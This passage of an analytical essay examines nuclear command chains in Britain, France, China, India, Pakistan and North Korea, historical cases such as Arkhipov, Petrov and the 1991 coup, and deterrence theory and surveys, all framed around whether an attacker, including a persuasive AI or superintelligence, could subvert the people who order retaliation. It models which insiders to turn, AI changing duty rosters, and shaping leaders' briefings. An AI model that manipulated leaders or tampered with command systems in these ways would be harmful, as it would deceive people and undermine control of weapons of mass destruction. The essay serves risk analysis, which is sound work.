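In Britain, only the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Two members of the Cabinet Office staff, one military and one civilian, help authenticate the order. Two officers at the naval command centre in Northwood check it again, and pairs of people repeat the check at every later stage. Former officials told Lewis and Tertrais that the chief of the defence staff did not also have to add his codes, contrary to what some historians believed.

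All British nuclear weapons are on submarines. To prevent an unauthorised launch, the government relies on the number of crew members who must act together, and considers electronic locks that need a code from outside unnecessary. Without such locks, a crew can also retaliate after London has been destroyed.

Each British prime minister since 1972 has written four letters of last resort, one for the commander of each submarine, in case a nuclear attack destroys the government. The options offered to them have included retaliating, holding fire, leaving the choice to the commander and placing the submarine under an ally's command. A letter is a standing order that an attacker cannot intercept or change once the submarine is at sea.

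The letters protect less against someone who influences the prime minister in peacetime, because one person writes all four. A prime minister who thought retaliation pointless might tell every commander to hold fire. Some may have done so without any foreign help, but the letters are secret, so the public can't tell. The secrecy also makes it hard for an attacker to know whether persuasion has worked, and any success might last only until the next prime minister writes new letters. Prime ministers can also secretly choose up to three ministers as deputies with authority over nuclear weapons, so an attacker might not know whom else to turn.

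The French president likewise needs nobody's consent to order a launch. Testimony by insiders suggests that the head of his personal military staff authenticates the order with a separate code, in which case every launch would also depend on that general. France also runs two parallel chains, one to carry out the order and another to verify that it is genuine. The second relies in most cases on a special unit of the gendarmerie. This arrangement is meant to prevent misuse, but an attacker could try to block a valid order by interfering with either chain.

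France has a reserve network to make sure that an order gets through, with antennas hung from balloons and vehicles that can scatter across the country. If the president dies, the president of the Senate succeeds him. Further emergency arrangements are secret, but they reportedly allow each president to name a last-resort authority whose identity almost nobody knows.

### China, India, Pakistan and North Korea

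Outsiders have inferred most of what they know about China's launch procedures. Official documents place the nuclear forces under the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. He was its only civilian member when Lewis and Tertrais wrote. They thought the decision to launch would probably be his alone, perhaps after formal consultation with the party's top leaders.

Chinese negative control looks unusually strict. Several steps in transmitting an order need at least two officers, and a launch stops automatically if any step fails verification. The analyst Gregory Kulacki says missiles and warheads are under different commands and each needs a separate order. If so, an attacker could prevent a launch by blocking either order. But the missile force also practises sending orders directly to launch units, bypassing the headquarters in between. Submarines on patrol cannot store their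 warheads separately, so the move to sea probably weakens this kind of control.

No public source describes who would take over China's nuclear forces if its leader suddenly died or fell ill. Lewis and Tertrais expect a succession crisis in that case. China may have secret arrangements, but on the public evidence, control of its nuclear forces depends heavily on one person.

India has a Political Council of senior ministers for nuclear decisions, but India's 2017 military doctrine leaves the final decision to the prime minister. The national security adviser connects the council with the nuclear forces. The political scientist Vipin Narang thinks the prime minister may in practice be unable to release weapons without the adviser. Indian officials say that alternative chains of command exist for retaliation if an attack kills the leadership, but they have not published the details.

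Pakistan comes closest to a collective decision. A committee of the prime minister, four other ministers, four military chiefs and the head of the organisation that manages the arsenal would try to reach consensus and could decide by majority vote. An attacker would have to turn about half of the ten members to block a decision. Lewis and Tertrais, however, consider the military leadership the real decision maker. A former official has said that three people each hold part of the code that enables the weapons, and any of them could presumably withhold their part. A 2010 law lets the prime minister delegate nuclear authority to senior officers, who may delegate it further. It is not publicly known whether any prime minister has done so.

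Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, probably requires the involvement of at least one person besides the prime minister.

North Korea's law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority, but a law passed in September 2022 provides that if an attack endangers his command and control, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a warning that killing the leadership would not remove the nuclear threat. North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026, and the text appeared online in November. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the revision strengthens Kim's authority over the nuclear forces.

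It is unclear whether "automatically" in the law means by a machine or by officers with standing orders. Officers are more likely for a poor country with a small arsenal, but Kim would then have to trust subordinates with weapons they could use in his absence. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) describes the problem as a balancing act between making the arsenal useful and keeping a highly personal system of rule. The law might also be a bluff, since the threat deters even if no such arrangements exist.

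If the arrangements exist, they would not help against persuasion, because a leader who has changed his mind is not under attack. Subversion might trigger them, because officers who found that an enemy had tampered with their command network might conclude that the condition in the law had been met. The plot could then lead to the launch it was meant to prevent.

### Authentication and personnel screening

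Authentication protects mainly against false orders. An attacker who could imitate the president's voice perfectly still could not start a launch without the code on the president's card. A forged order to call off a strike would presumably need the code too. Authentication can also delay a valid order. Blair writes that if a launch order reached American submarines without any earlier rise in alert, the boats would surface to confirm it.

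The codes only protect messages that travel down the chain of command. They do not verify the information going up to the leader, so he could be deceived and still use them correctly to give an order. The forged recordings that Shanahan worries about would affect the leader's judgement before any code was needed.

One proposed reform that Blair discusses would have the secretary of defense confirm that a launch order really came from the president, partly because hackers might learn to produce convincing false commands. The proposal covers only the first use of nuclear weapons. Extending it to retaliation would give an attacker one more person to turn.

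Personnel screening is meant to keep unreliable people out of nuclear posts. The officers who carry the American president's briefcase of strike options go through special selection, training and certification. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, the US armed forces also examine people before they take up nuclear duties and monitor them afterwards. These checks can exclude some people whom a foreign service might recruit, and a recruit is in more danger when colleagues watch one another. The checks are less suited to finding a loyal officer who has been deceived.

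Political leaders get no comparable screening. American voters choose their president, who receives nuclear authority on taking office. Knight-Boyle lists Richard Nixon's heavy drinking and John F. Kennedy's use of strong painkillers among the reasons people have questioned presidents' reliability, and a missile officer with either problem could expect to lose his post.

### Why shared points of failure matter most

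A simple model shows how much the layout of the chains affects an attacker's chances. Suppose that *k* separate chains could each retaliate, that each chain needs *m* people, and that the attacker turns each person with probability *p*, independently of the rest. A chain works only if nobody in it has been turned, so it fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The chance that every chain fails is

[1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ]ᵏ.

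With ten chains of four people and a 10 percent chance of turning each person, a single chain fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, but the chance that all ten fail is only about 0.00002, or one in 43,000.

Now suppose that all ten chains wait for an order from one leader, and that the attacker has a 5 percent chance of turning him, half the chance of turning any one officer. The chance of preventing retaliation rises to just over 5 percent, which is over 2,000 times higher than before, and almost all of it comes from the leader.

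The numbers are invented, but varying them shows which changes matter:

| Arrangement | Chance of turning each person | Chance that nobody retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| Ten chains of four people | 10% | 0.002% |
| The same chains after better screening | 5% | 0.000005% |
| The same chains against a stronger attacker | 20% | 0.5% |
| Ten chains of eight people | 10% | 0.4% |
| One leader whose refusal stops every chain | 5% | 5% |

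Stricter negative control adds people to each chain, and doubling their number makes complete failure about 150 times more likely. Screening helps a great deal lower down the chain, since halving *p* makes complete failure about 480 times less likely, but it does nothing about the leader. An attacker who worked only on the officers would need a 29 percent chance of turning each one to be as likely to succeed as an attacker with a 5 percent chance of turning the leader.

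The model's biggest weakness is that it treats the chains as independent. Officers in different chains have similar training, read the same news and may use the same equipment. An AI system that advised every command post would be another shared influence. Even a 1 percent chance that one deception or technical fault would disable all ten chains would be over 400 times the model's estimate of one in 43,000. The figure for individual recruits is therefore probably much too low for an attacker who can find something the chains have in common. This strengthens the conclusion that shared points of failure matter more than individual recruits.

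Other omissions make the attacker's task look easier than it is. The model leaves out the risk of discovery. If an attacker approaches 40 officers and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting the approach or giving it away, the chance of exposure is about 55 percent. The model also treats a refusal as final, although a crew might overpower or replace a colleague who would not act. Blocking most of the chains would not be enough to prevent retaliation either. In the basic example, between three and four of the ten would fail on average, and the rest could still destroy many cities.

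A single leader also has less control over retaliation in reality than in the model. Where officers can physically launch without him, they might retaliate against his wishes, as the older accounts of the Russian General Staff suggest. His colleagues might also remove him. Under the 25th Amendment to the US constitution, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, and the surviving submarines could wait while they did so. If they had an even chance of installing someone willing to retaliate, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 5 percent to about 2.5 percent, still far above the chance from recruiting officers one by one.

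Goldstein and Salib also identify the American president as a potential single point of failure. Their concern is assassination, and they suggest that a state threatened by advanced AI might give more people launch authority or build a system that launches unless someone cancels it at regular intervals. A persuaded leader could defeat such a system by continuing to cancel the launch. Giving more people authority would help only if subordinates could retaliate while the leader was alive and opposed to it. Few governments would want to give their officers that power, because the officers could then use nuclear weapons after a false alarm that the leader had recognised as one.

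## What past crises and betrayals show about people in the chain

Launch procedures determine who could delay retaliation, but they show little about whether those people would. The evidence on that question comes from a few episodes, mostly from the Cold War, in which someone in or near a nuclear chain of command hesitated, objected or changed sides.

Three kinds of behaviour are easy to confuse: an officer may doubt an ambiguous warning, resist a leader who seems unfit to give orders, or refuse to retaliate after a confirmed attack. An attacker who strikes first and relies on subversion needs officers who refuse to retaliate. The public record includes people who doubted warnings and people who resisted leaders, but nobody who refused to retaliate. Nobody has had the opportunity, because the only country ever attacked with nuclear weapons, Japan, had none of its own.

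### Doubting a warning

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft cornered the Soviet diesel submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic. The Americans did not know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and they dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Vadim Orlov, who led a team of radio eavesdroppers on board, described what followed in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The temperature had passed 45°C and men were fainting from bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. He shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the nuclear torpedo readied. After consulting the boat's political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, he decided to surface.

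Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, placed the most dangerous moment later. In an interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), he said that B-59 had already surfaced when Savitsky mistook the Americans' aggressive manoeuvres for an attack. Savitsky called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the torpedo officer. The historian Serhii Plokhy gives much the same account.

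Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower, and Savitsky died before the story became public. Arkhipov's only known public account, a 1997 talk titled *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, left out his own part and avoided the subject of nuclear weapons. He said only that a captain in that position could have dived and assumed he was at war. Accounts of the rules for firing the nuclear torpedo also conflict. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* describes Arkhipov, Savitsky and the political officer as the three whose votes counted. Drent (2003), in *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea*, compared Russian and American sources and found a different version more credible, in which the torpedo needed a special order from the defence minister.

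On either account, Savitsky changed his mind within minutes. This gives a would-be persuader only limited encouragement, because Arkhipov was a colleague of equal rank standing nearby, and in Ketov's version what he told Savitsky was true. A message from the enemy had worked much less well. According to Drent, B-59 had received the American surfacing signals in a broadcast from Moscow, but Savitsky still thought the explosions might be an attack. Being cut off also made him more inclined to use the weapon, so a subverter who isolated a submarine to keep it from retaliating would risk having the same effect on its captain.

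Stanislav Petrov's case is better documented. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites when the computer reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. He told his superiors the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, this was mainly because he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. The satellites had detected sunlight glinting off clouds. Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* adds that his superiors later reprimanded him for leaving details out of his logbook.

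The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably overstated, though there is no good reason to doubt his account. He had no authority to launch anything. The computer sent the alarm up the chain automatically, and three higher command centres still had to assess it. The Soviet Union had also organised its forces to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so a satellite warning could at most have led to the preliminary command. The missiles would have stayed in their silos until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. Still, nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm.

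An attacker might try to exploit this kind of scepticism by making a real strike look like a malfunction. That could delay retaliation by a country that plans to launch before the warheads land. It would achieve much less against a country that waits for explosions, because those would confirm the attack without satellite data.

### Resisting a leader

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major who had rescued downed pilots in Vietnam, was training to launch nuclear missiles. According to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*, he asked his instructor after class how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) recounts that he spent two years appealing, and that the Air Force maintained he had no "need to know" how to tell whether an order was lawful. He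 left the service and became a long-haul truck driver.

Hering told the board that heard his appeal that his oath bound him to carry out lawful orders, and that he wanted a way to recognise one. He had not refused an order. He worried that a president might start a nuclear war on a whim, a concern that had much less to do with retaliation.

Captain Larry Tilley objected to the offensive use of nuclear weapons during missile training in January 1981 (U.S. Claims Court, 1989). After learning at a briefing that an unprovoked first strike would be against US policy, he said he could turn his key in response to a valid order. The Air Force barred him from nuclear duty anyway and discharged him that November. The court found the discharge unlawful because Air Force rules required officers to report such doubts and did not allow the service to punish them for doing so. The court still let the Air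 Force keep him away from the missiles.

An Air Force official said that 49 missile officers were discharged on similar grounds between fiscal years 1979 and 1985, or about seven a year. Others presumably kept quiet about their doubts. The court remarked that, without protection, officers who wanted to stay in the service were unlikely to reveal a moral objection. A subverter might try to recruit these silent officers, but if their doubts resembled Tilley's, most would still retaliate. The board that dismissed Tilley concluded that he would launch only if he knew it was for defence. An officer with that scruple might hesitate if he could not tell whether his country had been attacked, but an attacker could not keep him uncertain for long.

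Resistance has also come from the top of the Pentagon, although the best-known instance is disputed. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency was collapsing, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check any nuclear launch order from the president with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. The OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, an official Pentagon history, quotes Schlesinger as later saying that if a White House order bypassed him, commanders were to send it to him and not act on it. The passage does not mention nuclear weapons. The next president, Gerald Ford, was furious to learn that Schlesinger himself had told reporters about the instruction.

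The journalist Garrett Graff later found an officer from a nuclear-armed unit in Bavaria who remembered seeing such an order. But Axios' *First look* (2022) reports that, as the officer recalled it, the order said no troops should deploy unless Kissinger had co-signed. That could describe a precaution against using soldiers in a political crisis. It is also hard to reconcile with the official history, which records that in June Schlesinger had told his staff to accept no guidance from Kissinger's department on any subject. The Nixon Foundation's *Let's look at the record*, a page that defends the former president, says there is no evidence for the nuclear version and quotes Graff's earlier statement that no document or other account had confirmed it. That statement is out of date because it predates the officer's recollection, but one anonymous memory from almost fifty years earlier does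 not settle the matter.

If Schlesinger did issue the nuclear version, he informally added a person to the American chain of command, and the change applied to retaliation as much as to an unprovoked launch. An attacker would have had to find out about this check before exploiting it, and commanders might have ignored it once they knew the country was under attack. Nixon gave no launch order, so the check was never tested.

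General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020 and 8 January 2021, and his intentions are disputed. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* described the calls as secret. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) notes that the book also claimed Milley had promised to warn China if he received an order to attack. Milley told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that intelligence had suggested the Chinese feared an American attack, and that he had called to reassure them. Eight people sat in on the first call and eleven on the second, and he had coordinated both with the offices of the defence secretaries.

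Later on 8 January the speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, phoned Milley to ask about President Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Milley then gathered key members of his staff to review the launch procedures. Critics accused him of inserting himself into the chain of command, which he denied. Greenberg and Jacobson (2021), in *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?*, point out that Defense Department guidelines give the chairman a part in the discussion before a decision to attack. By his own account, Milley was making sure that everyone followed the rules, and under those rules a valid order to retaliate would also go through.

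Milley's calls to Li are more relevant to persuasion. The top general of one nuclear power was trying to convince his counterpart in another that no attack was imminent, through a channel both sides kept open for that purpose. His message was true, but a government planning a surprise attack could send the same one. Whether Li believed him is not public.

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. On 18 August they cut the communications at his holiday house in Crimea, where duty officers were looking after his Cheget terminal. The officers lost contact with Moscow, and the next day they flew back there with the terminal, leaving Gorbachev in Crimea. The other two terminals belonged to Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, who was one of the plotters, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev. Until the coup collapsed on 21 August, Gorbachev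 had no means of authorising a launch, and the military leadership may have controlled all three terminals. By some accounts, the commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force agreed to ignore any launch order from the plotters.

Of these episodes, the coup comes closest to political capture. Within a day, a few insiders separated the leader of a nuclear superpower from his weapons without firing a missile. But they did not remove the country's ability to retaliate. If an attack had come that week, the response would have depended largely on Yazov, Moiseyev and the commanders below them, none of whom had any known reason to spare a foreign enemy. The coup would have protected an outside power from retaliation only if the people who took the terminals had been working for it.

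### Refusing to retaliate

The reasons these people gave for holding back would mostly no longer apply after a confirmed attack. Petrov doubted that missiles were coming, Hering feared an irrational president and Tilley objected to striking first. *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization?* (Kurtz, 2024) argues that Americans can count on the integrity of their military if an unstable president orders a nuclear attack. Officers with that integrity would presumably carry out a lawful order to retaliate. To refuse one, they would need a different reason, such as a belief that killing millions in return was pointless or wrong.

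Hering came to hold something like that belief. More than thirty years after leaving the Air Force, he told Slate's writer that he agreed nobody should ever turn a launch key, and added that perhaps he had not been a good match for the job. An officer on duty would have less time to reflect than he had. According to the Claims Court, American crews train so that only the codes distinguish a real launch from a practice one.

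Officers have never faced a confirmed nuclear attack, so the lack of refusals to retaliate is not evidence either way about whether they would obey. Some might refuse without any foreign help, but an attacker could not plan on that because it would have no way of knowing beforehand who they were or how many weapons they could hold back.

The known episodes are a biased sample. The submarine commanders tried to keep the story of B-59 quiet for almost 40 years, and Petrov's role became public only in 1998. The detailed cases all come from the United States and the Soviet Union, so they reveal little about officers in China, Pakistan or North Korea. People also remember Petrov because he was right, whereas an officer who wrongly confirmed a false alarm would probably never become famous if his superiors caught the mistake. The known cases therefore cannot show how common Petrov's scepticism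 is among officers. Nor would anything have happened yet to reveal it if a foreign service had already persuaded some officers not to retaliate.

### Spies

Espionage cases give better evidence that an enemy can reach people in secret posts. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who handled communications for the Atlantic submarine force, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and offered to sell secrets because he needed money. He later recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend in the Navy, and his own brother and son. He tried to recruit his daughter, who was in the Army, but she refused. The ring lasted about 17 years, until Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI, which arrested him in 1985.

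Walker and Whitworth mainly sold the settings for cipher machines, which let the Soviet Union read a large volume of naval messages. There is no public evidence that they gave the Soviets a way to block a launch order. Around 1980 Christopher Cooke, a junior officer on a Titan missile crew in Kansas, also volunteered classified information to the Soviet embassy. The Air Force discovered him within about a year.

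Walker and Cooke both volunteered, so their cases show that a foreign service can find willing insiders, but not that it can turn whichever officer it chooses. Walker's ring also shows how hard it is to keep recruits useful. After Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, he relied heavily on Whitworth for access. Whitworth grew uneasy, retired in 1983, and the next year wrote anonymously to the FBI offering to expose the ring. Undiscovered rings may have lasted longer.

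Sabotage is much harder to arrange than spying. A spy can copy documents whenever it is safe, and each delivery is valuable even if the next one fails, but a saboteur has to be on duty at the moment of the attack, along with everyone else the plan depends on. As the previous section described, blocking one squadron of 50 American missiles requires a recruit in at least four of its five crews. If each recruit were on duty a quarter of the time, on independent rosters, all four would be on duty together in only one shift out of 256. With day-long shifts, that would happen about once every eight months, and it would block only an eighth of the missile force. An AI that could see or change the rosters would help, but changing them would leave more evidence for investigators.

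The motives that lead people to sell secrets might not be enough to make them help prevent retaliation either. Walker sold secrets expecting to spend the money and go on living in his country. A missile officer bribed to do nothing would have to keep his side of the bargain after the people paying him had attacked his country and perhaps killed his family, and he would have little reason to expect the rest of the money. A recruit who did not know what he was helping with, such as a technician who thought he was installing a routine update, would be more dependable because he would have no decision to make when the attack came.

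## What theory and decision experiments show about the will to retaliate

After a nuclear attack, someone trying to dissuade a leader from retaliating could make an honest case by repeating Schelling's point that retaliation would kill millions of people without saving anyone. Strategists since the 1950s have therefore tried to explain why a leader might retaliate anyway, or at least why an attacker should expect retaliation.

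The persuader's argument assumes that retaliation can no longer achieve anything, but whether that is true depends on the attack. If the enemy still has missiles in reserve or an army on the border, retaliating might stop an invasion or protect an ally. If many of the defender's cities have survived, a leader may hold fire only because they fear a second strike. The argument works best when the attacker has already done all the damage it can and the defender has little left to protect.

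### Why the threat is hard to believe

A simple game shows the problem. Suppose an attacker values an unpunished attack at 10 points and its own destruction at −100. The defender loses 100 points if it is attacked and another 5 if it retaliates, because of the fallout, the further fighting and the moral burden of the killing.

| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
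| Attack without retaliation | +10 | −100 |
| Attack with retaliation | −100 | −105 |

Game theorists solve such a game backwards from the last move. After an attack, the defender loses 100 points if it holds fire and 105 if it retaliates, so it holds fire. The attacker can predict this, so it attacks, expecting to gain 10 points. Threatening to retaliate does not help, because the defender would make the same threat whether or not it meant it.

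One remedy is for the defender to give up the choice of whether to retaliate. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a side can gain bargaining power by binding itself, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. If the defender leaves a standing order to retaliate that nobody can cancel, the attacker gets −100 by attacking and 0 by not attacking, so it doesn't attack. The defender accepts a worse outcome if deterrence fails in exchange for making failure much less likely. The order also leaves nobody who could be persuaded not to retaliate. Few real standing orders are this binding, since a living leader can usually revoke them.

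Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, tested whether this kind of commitment affects the people it is aimed at. They surveyed more than 100 sitting members of the British parliament and more than 1,000 British citizens about an imagined war in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that a computer would launch automatically if it detected NATO forces, and others read that humans controlled the decision. Automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would launch. It made the politicians nine points more willing to back down, although on average they did not find the automated threat more believable.

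The effects are modest, and the threat in the scenario protects an invasion instead of answering a nuclear attack. The researchers also told respondents that the automated system existed. A real attacker would have to rely on the defender's claim, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that states have good reason to bluff.

A second remedy is uncertainty. Schelling called one version of it "the threat that leaves something to chance". A state may be unable to convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war on purpose, but it can credibly create a risk that one will start anyway, through panic, accident or a subordinate's decision. Let *q* again be the probability that a valid order goes out and the crews obey it. The attack is then worth

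10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10 − 110*q*

to the attacker, which is negative once *q* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the attacker stood to lose 1,000 points instead of 100, a *q* of about 1 percent would be enough to deter it.

Persuasion would therefore have to lower *q* a great deal to make an attack worthwhile. Even if a persuader halved *q* from 90 to 45 percent, which would be extraordinary, the attack would still cost the attacker 39.5 points on average. The attacker also cannot see *q*, so a leader who privately decides never to retaliate still deters attacks as long as he keeps that decision secret.

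Richard Nixon tried to exploit uncertainty about his state of mind. He told his chief of staff that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything, an idea he called the madman theory. The tactic does not seem to have worked on them.

The third remedy is a taste for revenge, which requires no machine or standing order. If the defender gains *v* points of satisfaction from hitting back, retaliating is worth −105 + *v*, which is better than −100 whenever *v* is greater than 5. A persuader would have to reduce *v* to 5 or less at the moment when the leader's desire for revenge is likely to be strongest.

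### Can a rational leader mean it?

The philosopher Gregory Kavka asked whether a rational and decent leader could sincerely intend to retaliate in the first place. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) describes a situation in which only the intention to do something terrible will probably prevent something equally terrible, but in which actually doing it would be wrong because it would bring no benefit. Kavka drew three uncomfortable conclusions:

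- It can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out.
- A rational and good person who sees the situation clearly cannot form that intention, because he knows he would have no good reason to act on it when the time came.
- It may therefore be right for such a person to corrupt himself, so that he becomes someone who would retaliate.

Kavka's later paper *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) gives a simpler example of the second conclusion. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. If you have the intention at midnight, you are paid before the afternoon and do not have to drink. Since you know you will have no reason to drink by then, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

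On Kavka's account, a decent and clear-headed leader who threatens retaliation may be bluffing, because he believes that carrying it out would be wrong. A persuader might only have to remind him of that belief. Governments can partly avoid this problem by assigning retaliation to people trained not to reconsider, or by choosing leaders who do not find the decision difficult.

David Gauthier replied in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) that a person should judge whole policies rather than each act separately. Suppose a sincere threat cuts the chance of an attack from 50 percent to 5 percent. In the game above, the defender's expected loss is 50 points without the threat and 5.25 points (0.05 × 105) with it, so the threat is the better policy. Gauthier argued that if it was rational to adopt the policy, it is rational to carry it out even when it fails to prevent an attack.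 In his view, anyone prepared to reconsider at that point never intended to retaliate, and so could not have had the protection that a sincere threat gives.

Derek Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example of Schelling's. A robber threatens a man's family to make him open his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is sensible, but that does not make his actions under its influence sensible. Gauthier later changed his position, holding in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) that a plan is worth continuing only while the agent expects to do better by it than he would have done without it. A leader whose country is in ruins because deterrence failed can hardly expect retaliation to leave him better off than if he had never planned it.

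The persuader therefore has a respectable philosophical case, but it is an old one that any leader with nuclear weapons could have heard from his own advisers. A superintelligence might argue it better or choose a better moment, but would add little to its content. If the attacker made the case openly, it would also meet the distrust that defeated Reagan's offer at Reykjavík.

### A simulated attack

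Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher in Hamburg, built a virtual-reality simulation to see what people do in the president's place. It is called The Nuclear Biscuit, after the president's code card. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D’Agostino, 2022) describes how an alarm sounds and an officer takes the participant to a secure room, where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. A voice from Strategic Command warns that the United States will lose all its land-based missiles if the clock reaches zero. The participant then sees three recommended attacks, the mildest of which would cause 5 to 15 million casualties. If the participant hesitates, the voice becomes more insistent.

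Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations between September and December 2021. They recruited Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, which supported the project. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, reports from an interview with Weiner that two-thirds of the participants chose to launch nuclear weapons, even when advisers had warned them that the alarm might be false. Riles doesn't give the number of participants, so the margin of error is unclear. Weiner says that people under this pressure fell back on learned phrases and habits, and thought more about protecting missiles than about saving lives. Weiner and Kütt deposited transcripts of the sessions and interviews in a public archive, with release set for December 2025 (*Nuclear Biscuit*, 2025).

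Most participants launched even though they had unusually good reasons to wait. Nothing had exploded, the warning might have been wrong, and a president who waited would still have his submarines. If many leaders would do the same, a persuader who planned to begin once the warning arrived might be too late to stop the order. The third who did not launch could still have retaliated later, and some of them may have wanted to see first whether the missiles were real.

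The simulation also gave participants several ways to attack and no equally prominent way to do nothing. Weiner later tested how much that matters in a survey experiment, which Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reported in August 2025. More people held back when the listed options included not launching. Some of those who would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest deaths chose not to launch, which suggests that they had wanted to refuse but had not thought of it under pressure. An attacker who could influence how a briefing presents the options might therefore achieve more than one with a brilliant argument that revenge is futile.

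### Surveys on nuclear use

Most survey experiments concern a country that uses nuclear weapons first. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the best known one in 2017. They asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that the United States would win, but with the loss of 20,000 American soldiers. A nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war and save those soldiers. Scientific American reports that about 56 percent approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 percent still approved when it would kill 2 million. About 59 percent would have supported a president who ordered either strike.

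*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, repeated the scenario with 2,957 American adults in autumn 2024 and varied the number of soldiers at risk. With 40,000 soldiers at risk, 50 percent chose the strike that killed 100,000 civilians and 35.9 percent chose the one that killed 2 million. With only 100 at risk, more than 20 percent still chose a nuclear strike, which in the larger attack meant killing 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved. A smaller share chose a nuclear strike with 40,000 soldiers at risk than had done so in the 2017 study with 20,000 at risk. The samples differed, so the drop may not reflect a change in American opinion.

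One version of the survey did not mention military deaths and said only that the war was causing political tension and public opposition. Support for a strike fell to about one in seven, and it did not exceed 20 percent even among the most punitive respondents. This is the most encouraging result for a persuader, because it suggests that many people who accept mass killing do so thinking it will save lives on their own side, and retaliation after a completed attack may save none. But the respondents were considering a war that their country was winning. They had not just lost their cities, so the survey cannot show how much of the lost support anger would restore.

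The options offered also changed people's answers. When respondents who had first seen only a strike that would kill 2 million people were also offered one that would kill 100,000, support for using nuclear weapons at all rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. Some described the smaller strike as a bargain. The same comparison could work against someone urging total restraint after an attack, because a leader horrified by the idea of destroying a whole country may see destroying one city as merciful and choose that instead.

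People who held at least five of eight punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty or a belief that some people deserve to suffer, were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as those who held one or none. Republicans favoured strikes about twice as often as Democrats, but the gap nearly vanished between people who were equally punitive. If the pattern carries over to retaliation, it matters a lot who holds office, and an attacker might find it easier to help a mild candidate win power than to make a vengeful leader less willing to retaliate. This is only a correlation, though, and several of the eight attitudes are close to ordinary political opinions.

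### Revenge

In *‘Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It’*, McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) give the most direct explanation of why leaders would retaliate. They argue that if people were perfectly rational, everyone would know that nobody would retaliate, and nuclear states would race to strike first. They think this has not happened because people everywhere recognise the desire for revenge and expect others to act on it. Evolution favoured this desire because it deterred attackers, but someone who feels it wants to make the other side suffer and is not thinking about deterrence. The pleasure he expects from revenge overrides his calculation of what he could lose.

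Their article is theoretical and does not measure how anyone would respond to a nuclear attack. Some of the evidence behind it comes from much smaller injuries. APS Observer's *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (2011) describes an experiment in which Swiss researchers scanned the brains of people whose partners had cheated them in a game played for money. As the victims considered punishing their partners, activity rose in the caudate nucleus, a part of the brain that processes rewards. Other studies have found that most people feel worse after taking revenge, but a leader would learn this only after launching, so it would do little to prevent retaliation.

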